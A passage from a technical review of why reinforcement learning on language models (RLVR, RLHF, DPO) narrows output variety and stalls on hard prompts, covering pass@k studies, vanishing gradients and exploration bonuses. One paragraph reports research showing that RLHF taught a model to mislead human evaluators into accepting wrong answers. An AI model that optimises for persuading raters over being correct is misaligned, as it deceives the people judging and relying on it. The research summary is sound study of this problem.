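The best-known reply is ProRL, which runs RLVR for much longer and uses several measures to keep entropy from collapsing. Its developers argued that earlier studies relied on domains such as mathematics, where base models may already be overtrained, and reported large gains at large k on puzzles that the starting model found difficult. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the ProRL model with its starting model, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They drew 8,192 samples for each of 1,547 mathematics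 problems. Both models solved 1,349 of the problems, the starting model alone solved 59, and the ProRL model alone solved 3. However, Wu and colleagues confirmed the gains on some puzzles, where the ProRL model scored near-perfectly and the starting model struggled even after extensive sampling.

They also compared token entropy with the entropy of final answers for five RLVR-trained models, using 32 samples per problem:

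| Trained model | Token entropy, before and after | Answer entropy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Answer entropy fell in all five models, while token entropy rose in two. High token entropy is poor evidence that a model is exploring, because longer reasoning gives the wording more places to vary without changing the answer. The fall in answer entropy is not clear evidence of harm. Most of these problems have one correct answer, and accuracy rose in every model, so much of the lost variety must have been mistakes. The 59 lost problems are better evidence of harm than the fall in answer entropy.

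Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k declines but argue that the average may fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems. A typical run samples eight rollouts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the favoured solutions and so lower the average.

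Researchers tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They scored each failure as −1, so a group of eight failures still produced an update, which made those wrong answers less likely. Their full method, which gives most weight to such problems, raised pass@256 on a 2025 competition set from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the change was at most 0.4 points. These results are good evidence that much of the loss is avoidable, but weaker evidence that RLVR greatly improves pass@k when k is large.

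Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also kept nearly all of the accuracy gain from training without the loss of variety. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, their RLVR-trained model scored 19.8% on a single attempt, compared with 10.3% for its base model. At 256 attempts the two were about level, at 61.4% and 61.6%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. This combination scored 19.0% on one attempt and 67.5% at 256, although its lead over the base model at 256 was within the margin of error. The method requires running both models at every step.

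There is also some evidence that broader sampling helps. *BroRL* (2025) reports that using hundreds of rollouts per problem produced further gains in models that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of ProRL. Higher scores alone don't show whether a model has found new solutions or become more reliable on old ones, so this result doesn't directly answer Yue and colleagues.

By late 2026, the disagreement had narrowed. Several groups on both sides find that standard RLVR on mathematics makes answers more reliable but loses the ability to solve some problems at large k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that training helps on prompts where the model's most common answer is correct, and can do harm on prompts where the correct answer is present but rare. Other training methods may do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in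 LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's. Results may also differ for agents, which work over several steps. In November, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) summarised earlier work as showing that reinforcement learning can enable agents to solve problems that their base models could not.

Part of the remaining question is how to define expansion. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines it as solving a problem that the base agent cannot solve with any number of attempts. No finite experiment can establish that the base agent would never succeed. A base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually fail 256 times in a row, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating pass rates at large k as a perfect measure of what a base model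 can reach. For a user, raising a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two is as useful as adding a new ability.

All of these results concern RLVR. The losses and the remedies may not carry over to RLHF, where even a group of failed responses gives a training signal.

### Repeating a failed answer within a conversation

Pass@k assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but in a chat, earlier attempts stay in the prompt and can make the next one worse. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on conversations with planted wrong answers, which appeared either as a suggestion from the user or as the assistant's own earlier reply. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested the wrong answer and 37% when it appeared as an earlier reply. On programming problems that each model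 had failed on its first attempt, accuracy fell by 45% and 36%, respectively.

Repetition made the effect stronger. In three small open-weight models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five. The team also gave seven open-weight models difficult four-option science questions and counted how many wrong answers matched the planted one. After ten repetitions, at least 75% of wrong answers matched it in every model, and over 98% did in two of them. If the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, 33% would have matched.

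Correct examples narrowed the output as well. Without an example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs in 50 attempts at each of three coding problems. When one working program appeared five times as its own earlier reply, it wrote only one distinct program across all 50 attempts at each problem.

This could explain why a chatbot keeps proposing the same broken fix, and why opening a new chat can help. Every model in the study was already fine-tuned, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning causes the copying. The researchers also wrote the failed turns themselves, repeating one mistake, whereas a real conversation would contain the model's actual attempts. The effect isn't specific to hard prompts. Accuracy before the planted mistake was only weakly related to accuracy after it, so models also went wrong on problems they could normally solve.

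Training can reduce the problem. When Nam and colleagues included planted mistakes in RLVR, accuracy in such conversations was 43–60% higher than with ordinary RLVR. However, the models did not reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes.

### The rhyming-poetry conjecture

A request for a good poem can also be a hard prompt, but no program can check the result. ChatGPT seemed to write only rhyming quatrains, even when the user wanted another kind of poem. One conjecture from the 2022 discussion of mode collapse was that quatrains were a safe template that let the model avoid a task it could not do.

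A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a reward model always gives a rhyming quatrain 0.6, but gives an unrhymed poem 0.9 if it succeeds and 0.2 if it fails. If the language model succeeds one time in ten, its unrhymed poems average 0.27. Each success makes it more likely to write unrhymed verse, but the failures are nine times as common and outweigh the successes, so training shifts it towards the quatrain. Once it rarely tries unrhymed verse, it has few successes to learn from.

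In this example the model did sample the better kind of poem, so the conjecture differs from the simplest exploration explanation, in which the model never samples it. At the model's level of skill, the quatrain was the better choice. Extra sampling would help only if training could pick out the rare successes and reinforce whatever made them work. The quatrains may also have a simpler explanation. Raters may have liked rhyme, or the example responses may have contained little else.

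A test could compare the same model before and after preference training on a set of writing prompts. Human judges would first rate how often the earlier version writes something good for each prompt. If the conjecture is right, the template should become most common on the prompts where the earlier version succeeded least often, even among prompts that allow equally many kinds of answer. A stronger test would first teach the model to write good unrhymed verse, then repeat the preference training with the same reward model. Quatrains should become less common if the model had used them because it lacked that skill, but remain if the reward model simply gives rhyme higher scores.

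There is little direct evidence of this kind for preference-trained models on hard open-ended prompts. The leading models on ModeBench gave a narrower range of answers at Level 3 but still solved nearly all the problems, so there was little failure to avoid. Nam and colleagues found less variety in open-ended answers after an example, but they did not sort those prompts by how often the model could answer them well.

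## Why training may never reach better answers to hard prompts

According to the exploration hypothesis, a model gets stuck on poor or repetitive answers because it almost never samples better ones, and training reinforces only sampled answers. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in RLVR is that some correct answers are missing from the model's rollouts even though they have real probability under the model.

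Too little exploration can explain a failure only if three conditions hold. The better answer must earn a higher reward than the usual one, since otherwise training wouldn't favor it even if the model sampled it. The better answer must also be so rare that it doesn't appear in the rollouts, and training on other prompts must not make it common enough to appear.

### How rare answers become rarer

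Suppose a user asks for an original metaphor about time. The policy compares time to a river 90% of the time, to a thief 9.9% of the time, and to something fresh 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0. A typical group of 16 rollouts contains 14 rivers and two thieves, with an average reward of 0.59. The river scores slightly above the average, so the update makes it more likely, and the thief becomes less likely. A fresh metaphor would have scored far above the average, but the update can't reinforce it because the policy didn't sample one.

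Its probability still changes. A language model gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the probability of every other option. Suppose the policy has one score per answer, and the update adds 0.1 to the river's score and subtracts 0.1 from the thief's. The fresh image's probability then falls from 0.100% to 0.092%. After ten such updates, it is 0.040% and the river's is 98.5%. The chance that a group of 16 contains the fresh image has dropped from 1.6% to 0.6%. *BroRL* finds a similar side effect in RLVR: when the sampled tokens earn positive reward on balance, an update lowers the scores of all unsampled tokens, including correct ones.

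The loop weakens as it runs. Once nearly every rollout is a river, the rewards in a group are almost all equal, so the updates shrink. A fresh image also has a large effect when the model happens to sample one. In a group of 15 rivers and one fresh image, the fresh image scores 0.375 above the average, while each river scores only 0.025 below it.

Theorists have studied whether such a loop can last forever in bandit problems, where each choice earns an immediate reward and nothing carries over to the next. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the standard sampled-gradient method keeps trying every action and eventually settles on the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate, without an exploration bonus. But *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) analyses a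 different update rule, which adds each sampled action's reward, divided by its probability, to that action's score. Under this rule, there is a positive chance that the policy samples only worse actions forever. The loop therefore need not be permanent, but an eventual guarantee is of little use in a fine-tuning run that visits each prompt only a few times.

Even when a model samples a rare correct answer, training may not reinforce it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to write computer-checkable proofs, with 32 attempts per theorem, and ranked the attempts at each theorem by their original probability. Training had often raised the probability of the most common correct proofs, but almost never that of the rarest. The loss function does not favour common proofs, so the researchers suspected the optimiser. They then gave rare correct proofs a higher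 reward and strengthened the KL penalty. With the same number of attempts, the model solved 8,023 of 9,600 theorems during training, compared with 7,860 under the standard method. Some of the standard method's shortfall therefore came from how it used its attempts rather than from what they lacked.

### When every rollout fails

The argument is simplest when a program checks the answers. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, write the advantage of rollout i, which sets the direction and size of its update, as

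A_i = r_i − mean(r)

A rollout's advantage is its reward r_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the mean reward over all rollouts for the same prompt. If one rollout in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 0.94 and each failure's is −0.06. If all 16 fail, every advantage is 0, and so is the update from that prompt. A larger batch of prompts or a longer run doesn't help while all of a prompt's rollouts keep failing.

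The exact zero comes from subtracting the group's average. Chen and colleagues avoided it by scoring every failure as −1, but the resulting update contains no information about which unsampled answer is right.

If a rollout succeeds with probability 0.001, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. On average, the model must visit the prompt 63 times to get one useful group. Ten visits give only a 15% chance of any signal at all. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for a group of G rollouts with success probability p:

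P(signal) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The last term covers groups in which every rollout succeeds, which also give no update. The probability that a group gives an update is highest at p = 0.5, and for very small p it is close to Gp.

| Success probability per rollout | Chance of a signal with 16 rollouts | Chance of a signal with 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 99% |
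| 0.001 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 5% |

More rollouts help a great deal when the success probability is around 0.01, but at 0.0001 even 512 usually find nothing.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a run on a task far beyond the base model, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Liao and colleagues trained three models on 15,000 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty. Each problem came up about four times, with four or eight rollouts each time. Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct rollout for 40.2% of the problems, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B.

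The same data count against a strict version of the hypothesis. Without training, the three models failed on 56.9%, 29.8% and 21.8% of the problems, so learning from some problems had enabled them to solve others. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found similar transfer in a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually let the model solve the hard version, with no change to the algorithm. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, though. Qu and colleagues found that mixing easy problems into a set of hard mathematics problems did not help with the hard ones.

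### How a learned reward changes the problem

In RLHF, a group of failed answers seldom produces a zero update, because reward-model scores are rarely identical. Suppose four failed answers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Their average is 0.35, so the last answer has an advantage of 0.25 and becomes more likely, although it is wrong. Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so tiny differences in score can produce a full-sized update.

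*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) added reward-model scores to a checker's verdicts so that learning could continue when every rollout failed. But the scores help only if they reflect progress towards a correct answer. On 750 responses to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically, a reward model specialised in mathematics accepted 46.4% of wrong answers at a lenient threshold and 18.1% at the strictest one tested. The best rule-based checker accepted none. The two were combined so that a wrong answer could never receive a higher reward than a correct one. On tests with such problems, a model trained on the combination scored 66.3, compared with 54.6 for the reward model alone and 57.1 for the checker alone.

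*CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO with graded rewards reinforces failed responses that score above their group's average, and argues that this contributes to early collapse. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same effect when the reward combines correctness with side goals such as length. If every answer in a group is wrong, the side goals alone determine the update, and a wrong answer can get a positive advantage just for being shorter.

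When training rewards human approval, the wrong answers it reinforces may be the most convincing ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. RLHF raised human evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. With the first reward model, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. The rise was similar with the second.

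RLHF on a hard prompt therefore seems likely to concentrate the policy on the best-sounding wrong answer it can sample. This is an inference, because Wen and colleagues measured persuasion and correctness but not variety, and none of these studies tested whether a preference-trained model's answers converge on one wrong answer as prompts get harder.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument that RLHF needs no special exploration. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty with coefficient β. The policy that best balances reward and penalty can then make a response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 1, that factor is 2.7, so even the best response can rise only from 0.1% to 0.27%, and missing it makes little difference. But with β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000,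 which is almost no restriction, and the guarantee on learning speed weakens by the same factor. The proposed algorithm also draws one response in every pair from the reference model, so it keeps sampling from a distribution that hasn't narrowed, whereas standard RLHF samples only from the current policy.

### Slow learning with perfect exploration

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, showed that learning can stall even when missing samples aren't the problem. They proved that if the rewards for a prompt vary little across the model's responses, the expected gradient is also small:

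‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ · STD(r)^(2/3)

V(x) is the average reward on prompt x, L is the length of the response, and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs change when its weights change. STD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. The expected gradient is the average over infinitely many rollouts, so more sampling cannot make it larger. The bound holds however low the average reward is. The gradient is weak both when the model almost always fails and when it almost always succeeds.

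The team looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts whose reward was low on average and hardly varied. In two of these, one on answering questions about stories and the other on describing tables, reinforcement learning changed the reward least on the prompts where it had initially varied least (correlations of 0.48 and 0.46). The correlations were much weaker for SFT (0.05 and 0.16).

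The researchers also ran experiments in which insufficient exploration could not explain the results. They used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then, for some examples, they rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly learned them. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/STD² for reinforcement learning, but no faster than ln(1/STD) for SFT. With 0/1 rewards and a success probability of 0.001, these expressions are about 1,000 and 3.5, before constants.

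The metaphor example has the same problem. The expected gradient weights each answer by its probability, so it raises the river's score about 21 times as fast as the fresh image's. The fresh image therefore loses probability at first, even with unlimited rollouts. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a similar case with three actions. When the best action started at 1%, the second-best at 5% and the worst at 94%, the policy first moved towards a suboptimal action, even with exact gradients. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy converged quickly on the best action.

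Part of the stall is therefore an optimisation problem. Liao and colleagues put more emphasis on sampling, because the expected gradient on a hard prompt need not be zero even when nearly every group gives a zero update. Both explanations can be true. With a success probability of 0.001 and 16 rollouts, about one visit to the prompt in 63 produces a large update and the rest produce none, so the average gradient is small. Extra rollouts make the estimate of that average more reliable but don't make the average larger.

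This objection to the exploration hypothesis is strongest when exploration means only drawing more rollouts from the same policy. In the controlled experiments, "perfect exploration" meant that training included every possible answer, weighted by its probability under the policy. Exploration can also mean finding rare answers and giving them more weight than that. SFT did this in the same experiments by putting all its weight on the correct label, and it succeeded.

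On the story questions, raising the temperature, the learning rate or an entropy bonus did not lift the average training reward above the 0.10 reached with default settings, but starting with SFT raised it to 0.54. For some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts recovered 96% of the reward obtained after full SFT. However, the 2023 experiments did not include rewards learned from human feedback.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to RLHF in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They proved that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. One reward model ranked responses exactly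 as the stand-in did, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five less accurate ones. Training with it improved the stand-in's score much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the first-epoch gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the stand-in's score. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and longer training on the inaccurate ones could eventually lower the stand-in's score.

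The 2025 paper also includes a more hopeful result for a simplified policy with exact gradients. If the reward model scores a good response far enough above all others, the learning time is at most proportional to one over that response's initial probability. A clear reward helps, but the upper bound on learning time is still 100 times longer for a response that starts at 0.1% than for one that starts at 10%. Neither paper measured the variety of answers, and their results better explain why a model may be slow to move away from a bad answer than why its answers became less varied.

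### Predictions that separate the explanations

If the sampling loop causes mode collapse, collapse should not appear in SFT or DPO, where the model samples nothing during training. Collapse after SFT on varied examples would need another cause. The model text-davinci-002 gave fixed answers without on-policy reinforcement learning, which counts against the loop as a complete explanation. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because the model's training examples may have been narrow to begin with. Even if SFT does narrow a model, the loop could narrow it further during RLHF.

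If too little exploration causes mode collapse, adding exploration while keeping the reward and objective fixed should reduce it. If the objective favours a single answer, better exploration should only help the policy find that answer sooner. If raters prefer familiar answers, they will still rate the new answers from a wider search lower. The gains in *BroRL*, which raised the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512, fit the exploration hypothesis. A sharper test keeps the amount of sampling similar and changes only its direction. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a second round of attempts at mathematics problems on which every rollout had failed, listing its earlier wrong answers in the prompt as mistakes to avoid. Compared with plain extra attempts, this raised pass@1 by 7.3 points and pass@k by 10.0 points. A failed intervention is harder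 to interpret, because the added exploration may still not have reached a good answer. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task, for example, rewards for diversity did not help a model that never succeeded.

The hypothesis also predicts that learning will resume once training supplies good responses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports a test of this on five models. In each of three rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts, then continued with RLVR. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This result can't separate missing samples from vanishing gradients, because a model that sometimes succeeds also has more varied rewards. The same kind of experiment would be more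 useful for testing the rater explanation. If a preference-trained model learns a better kind of answer from examples and then loses it under the same reward model, the reward is probably at fault.

Finally, if too little exploration causes collapse, it should be worse on hard prompts than on easy ones. This prediction is clearest for RLHF, where a group of failures still changes the policy. In RLVR, a prompt on which every rollout fails produces no update of its own, so any narrowing on that prompt must come from training on others. If the objective causes collapse, the severity should depend on the gaps between rewards. If the raters cause it, the severity should depend on how strongly they prefer the familiar answer. Neither has to vary with difficulty. A fair test would measure how much the variety of answers to each prompt changes during training, since hard prompts may start out with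 more or less varied answers. It would also count the loss of acceptable answers separately from the loss of mistakes. The existing evidence, from ModeBench and the Olmo 3 models, is mixed.

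## Exploration bonuses in preference training

Researchers can test the exploration explanation by adding exploration to preference training. Standard methods explore passively, meaning the policy samples from its own probabilities and nothing encourages it to try responses it seldom gives. Since 2024, several groups have added a bonus for such responses. They mostly study whether the bonus improves answers, and less often whether it makes them more varied.

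### When passive exploration fails

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that passive exploration can make online DPO very slow to find a good policy. In each round of online DPO, the current policy samples two responses to a prompt, a rater picks the better one, and training fits the policy to all the pairs collected so far. When the KL coefficient β is small, online DPO can fail for some reference models to reach a near-optimal policy until the number of rounds is exponentially large in 1/β (Proposition 2.1).

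The proof uses a prompt with only two possible responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and an ordinary one with a reward of 0.5. The reference model gives the good response a probability of exp(−c/β), where c is a small constant, so nearly every pair consists of the ordinary response twice. The DPO loss for a pair is

−log σ( β log[ π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) ] − β log[ π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋) ] )

where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. If both are the same response, the two terms cancel and the loss is log 2 for every policy. Such a pair gives training no reason to leave the reference model, so the next round samples from the same distribution. With c = 1/8 and β = 0.02, there is a 37% chance that the good response has still not appeared after 259 rounds. With β = 0.01, there is the same chance after about 134,000 rounds.

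The proposition shows that a bad case exists, but not how common it is. The exponential growth comes from the construction, which makes the good response rarer as β shrinks. The proof also requires β to be below about 0.087. Xie and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments, although the scale of the rewards matters as much as β. The policy in the example also never narrows, because the reference model already gave the ordinary response almost all the probability and training leaves it there. The example is therefore a better model of failure on a hard prompt than of lost variety.

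### Optimism about untried responses

The usual remedy for too little exploration in reinforcement learning is optimism in the face of uncertainty. Suppose raters have often compared the river and the thief as metaphors for time, but have never seen a new metaphor. Their choices are equally consistent with a low or a high reward for the new metaphor. An optimistic learner assumes the high reward, so the policy starts to produce new metaphors, and the raters compare them with the river. If the raters prefer a new metaphor, the learner has found a better answer, and if they don't, its estimated reward falls and the policy stops producing it. A learner that assumed the low reward would not produce new metaphors, so it would never collect the comparisons needed to correct its estimate.

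Classical algorithms put a confidence interval around each estimated reward and act on its upper end. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, explain that such intervals are extremely difficult to construct for large neural networks. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, avoids them by building optimism into the fit. Among the reward functions that explain the comparisons about equally well, it favours one under which the best policy would score highest. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies one, because r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Optimism about rewards therefore becomes a single extra term in the DPO objective:

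minimise over π: DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ | x)

The sum runs over responses ỹ sampled from the reference model, and α sets the strength of the term. Minimising the term makes those responses less likely and others more likely. The DPO loss has the opposite effect on responses that have won their comparisons, and this effect grows as comparisons accumulate.

In the two-response example, the DPO loss on the uninformative pairs is the same for every policy. The extra term makes training favour a policy that no longer produces the ordinary response, so the good one appears in the next round. More generally, Xie and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons XPO needs does not have to grow exponentially with 1/β. It depends instead on how well a single, ideally chosen set of responses could cover everything the candidate policies might produce.

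This guarantee assumes that training finds the global minimum of the objective. Real training takes small gradient steps, and if it starts at the reference model, the extra term has no effect at first, on average. This is because the average of log π over the reference model's samples is highest when the two models are equal, so its gradient there is zero. Once the simple policy from the previous section, with one score per answer, has moved away from the reference model, the term changes each score in proportion to π − π_ref. It therefore pushes the policy further in whatever direction it has already moved, which need not be towards untried answers. For example, if DPO has already lowered the fresh image's probability from 0.100% to 0.092%, the term lowers its score slightly further. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is non-convex, and they expect it to become harder to optimise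 as β shrinks, which is when the guarantee matters most.

### Win rates and sample efficiency

To test XPO, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model as the rater. They ran the same procedure with and without the extra term, which they switched off in the last round. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, the win rate was 29.4% with the term and 27.3% without it. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it was 27.2% with the term and 24.9% without it. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can shift these figures by 3–4 points, which is more than either gain.

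They also claim better sample efficiency, because XPO performed about as well as a published model whose training used four times as many responses. XPO scored higher than that model on Arena-Hard (27.2% against 23.1%) and lower on AlpacaEval 2 (29.4% against 31.7%). But plain DPO, which used as few responses as XPO, also beat the published model on Arena-Hard, so the comparison is weak evidence that the bonus itself reduces the number of responses needed.

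Cen and colleagues' method, VPO, uses a similar term but lets the developer choose which responses the term pushes down. It also reverses the term's sign when the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, where caution about untried responses is safer than optimism. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derived nearly the same term as XPO's for its method, SELM, which replaces the reference model with the latest policy after every round. SELM raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of two models by 16.2 and 11.8 points, but these gains are measured against the starting models, so they include the effect of ordinary preference training.

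The guarantee for XPO still gets exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this to comparisons saturating. For example, if two responses have rewards 5 and 8 points above that of a poor reference response, they beat it 99.3% and 99.97% of the time under the standard preference model. It takes hundreds of such comparisons to tell them apart. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 95% of the time.

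Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore periodically replaces the model that supplies the second response with a better one. It also bases the bonus on the probability of winning a comparison instead of on the reward. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the range of rewards, to the seventh power. On AlpacaEval 2, SE-POPO won 40.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. On held-out prompts scored by the reward model used in training, their win rates were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4%, respectively. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that the second test is closer to real use, because the same people or model would normally supply the preferences in both training and evaluation. By that standard, exploration improved the win rate over DPO by less than one percentage point. Answers were also about 4% longer with either bonus, which the researchers attribute to the extra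 term.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods typically apply a uniform bonus across tasks, and proposes one that depends on the data already collected. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) returns to adding an explicit uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, and extends the theory to penalties other than the usual KL penalty.

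### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind the earlier bonuses doesn't deliver optimism at all. In that theory, the bonus for a reward function r is the highest score that any policy could reach under it, after the KL penalty. This has an exact formula:

bonus(r) = β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ]

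where E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. Now substitute the reward that a policy implies, r = β log(π/π_ref) + c. The reference probabilities cancel, the policy's probabilities add up to 1, and the bonus equals c whatever the policy is. The constant c raises the reward of every response to the prompt equally, so it changes no comparison and no probability. A bonus that depends only on c cannot encourage exploration.

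The criticism applies to the general formula more than to the methods people used. Cen and colleagues had already noticed the free constant and removed it by requiring rewards to average zero over a chosen set of responses. SELM subtracts the reference model's average reward, which leaves a useful term. Li and colleagues concede that the implemented versions work and count them as special cases of their own bonus. Their criticism is stronger for some other penalties, where the uncorrected bonus discourages exploration because it is largest when the policy equals the reference model.

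The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) grows as the policy gives less probability to responses that the reference model sampled. The simplest of its three versions subtracts the average probability of those responses. In practice, the bonus applies only to responses that lost their comparison, to avoid making the winners less likely.

They compared the methods on two models over three rounds of training. These are win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, with the usual KL penalty:

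| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

GEB beat plain DPO on both models, which none of the earlier bonuses did. It still did so when Li and colleagues repeated the runs five times, with average gains of 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama. Five of these six gains were statistically significant. Li and colleagues chose the best-performing of several bonus strengths, and plain DPO doesn't get this tuning, so the true gains may be slightly smaller.

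The bonus led the Llama and Mistral policies to sample responses in the last round that were less probable under the reference model than those of the DPO policies. But the responses were hardly more varied. Distinct-2 was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB. A policy can move to rarer responses and then repeat them, so less probable responses aren't necessarily more varied. Distinct-2 was also computed over the whole collection of sampled responses, so it is weak evidence of how often a policy repeats answers to a single prompt.

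A toy experiment by Li and colleagues shows how too little exploration can make a policy collapse onto a worse option. They set up a bandit problem with 1,000 options and a starting policy that rarely chose the best one. Over 5,000 steps, each with 64 samples arranged in 32 preference pairs, DPO moved nearly all its probability onto a worse option because it never sampled the best. All three versions of GEB found the best option with the same rewards and number of samples, so the exploration bonus made the difference. However, the successful policies then concentrated on the best option, so exploration changed which option the policy collapsed onto but did not prevent collapse.

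In later work on RLVR, two of the same researchers showed that a policy can collapse without any shortage of exploration. In *LAD* (2026), Li and Li used GRPO to train a policy on a bandit with 50 options, including three separate groups of good ones. The policy initially chose all 50 options equally often, but training still concentrated it on a single option.

### Rewarding novelty

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a novelty reward to ordinary RLHF with PPO to restore variety, which it measures for each prompt. As the policy writes, a small network predicts how the next token will change the reference model's internal representation of the text, and the novelty reward grows with the prediction error. The network keeps learning during training, so familiar continuations become predictable and get a smaller reward. Only tokens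 that weren't the policy's most probable choice, about a fifth of all tokens, receive the reward.

The team trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on two separate tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions. For each task, they drew ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts. The table covers the two Gemma models, from Google. It gives the average embedding similarity of answers to the same prompt (lower means more varied) and the reward model's score for quality.

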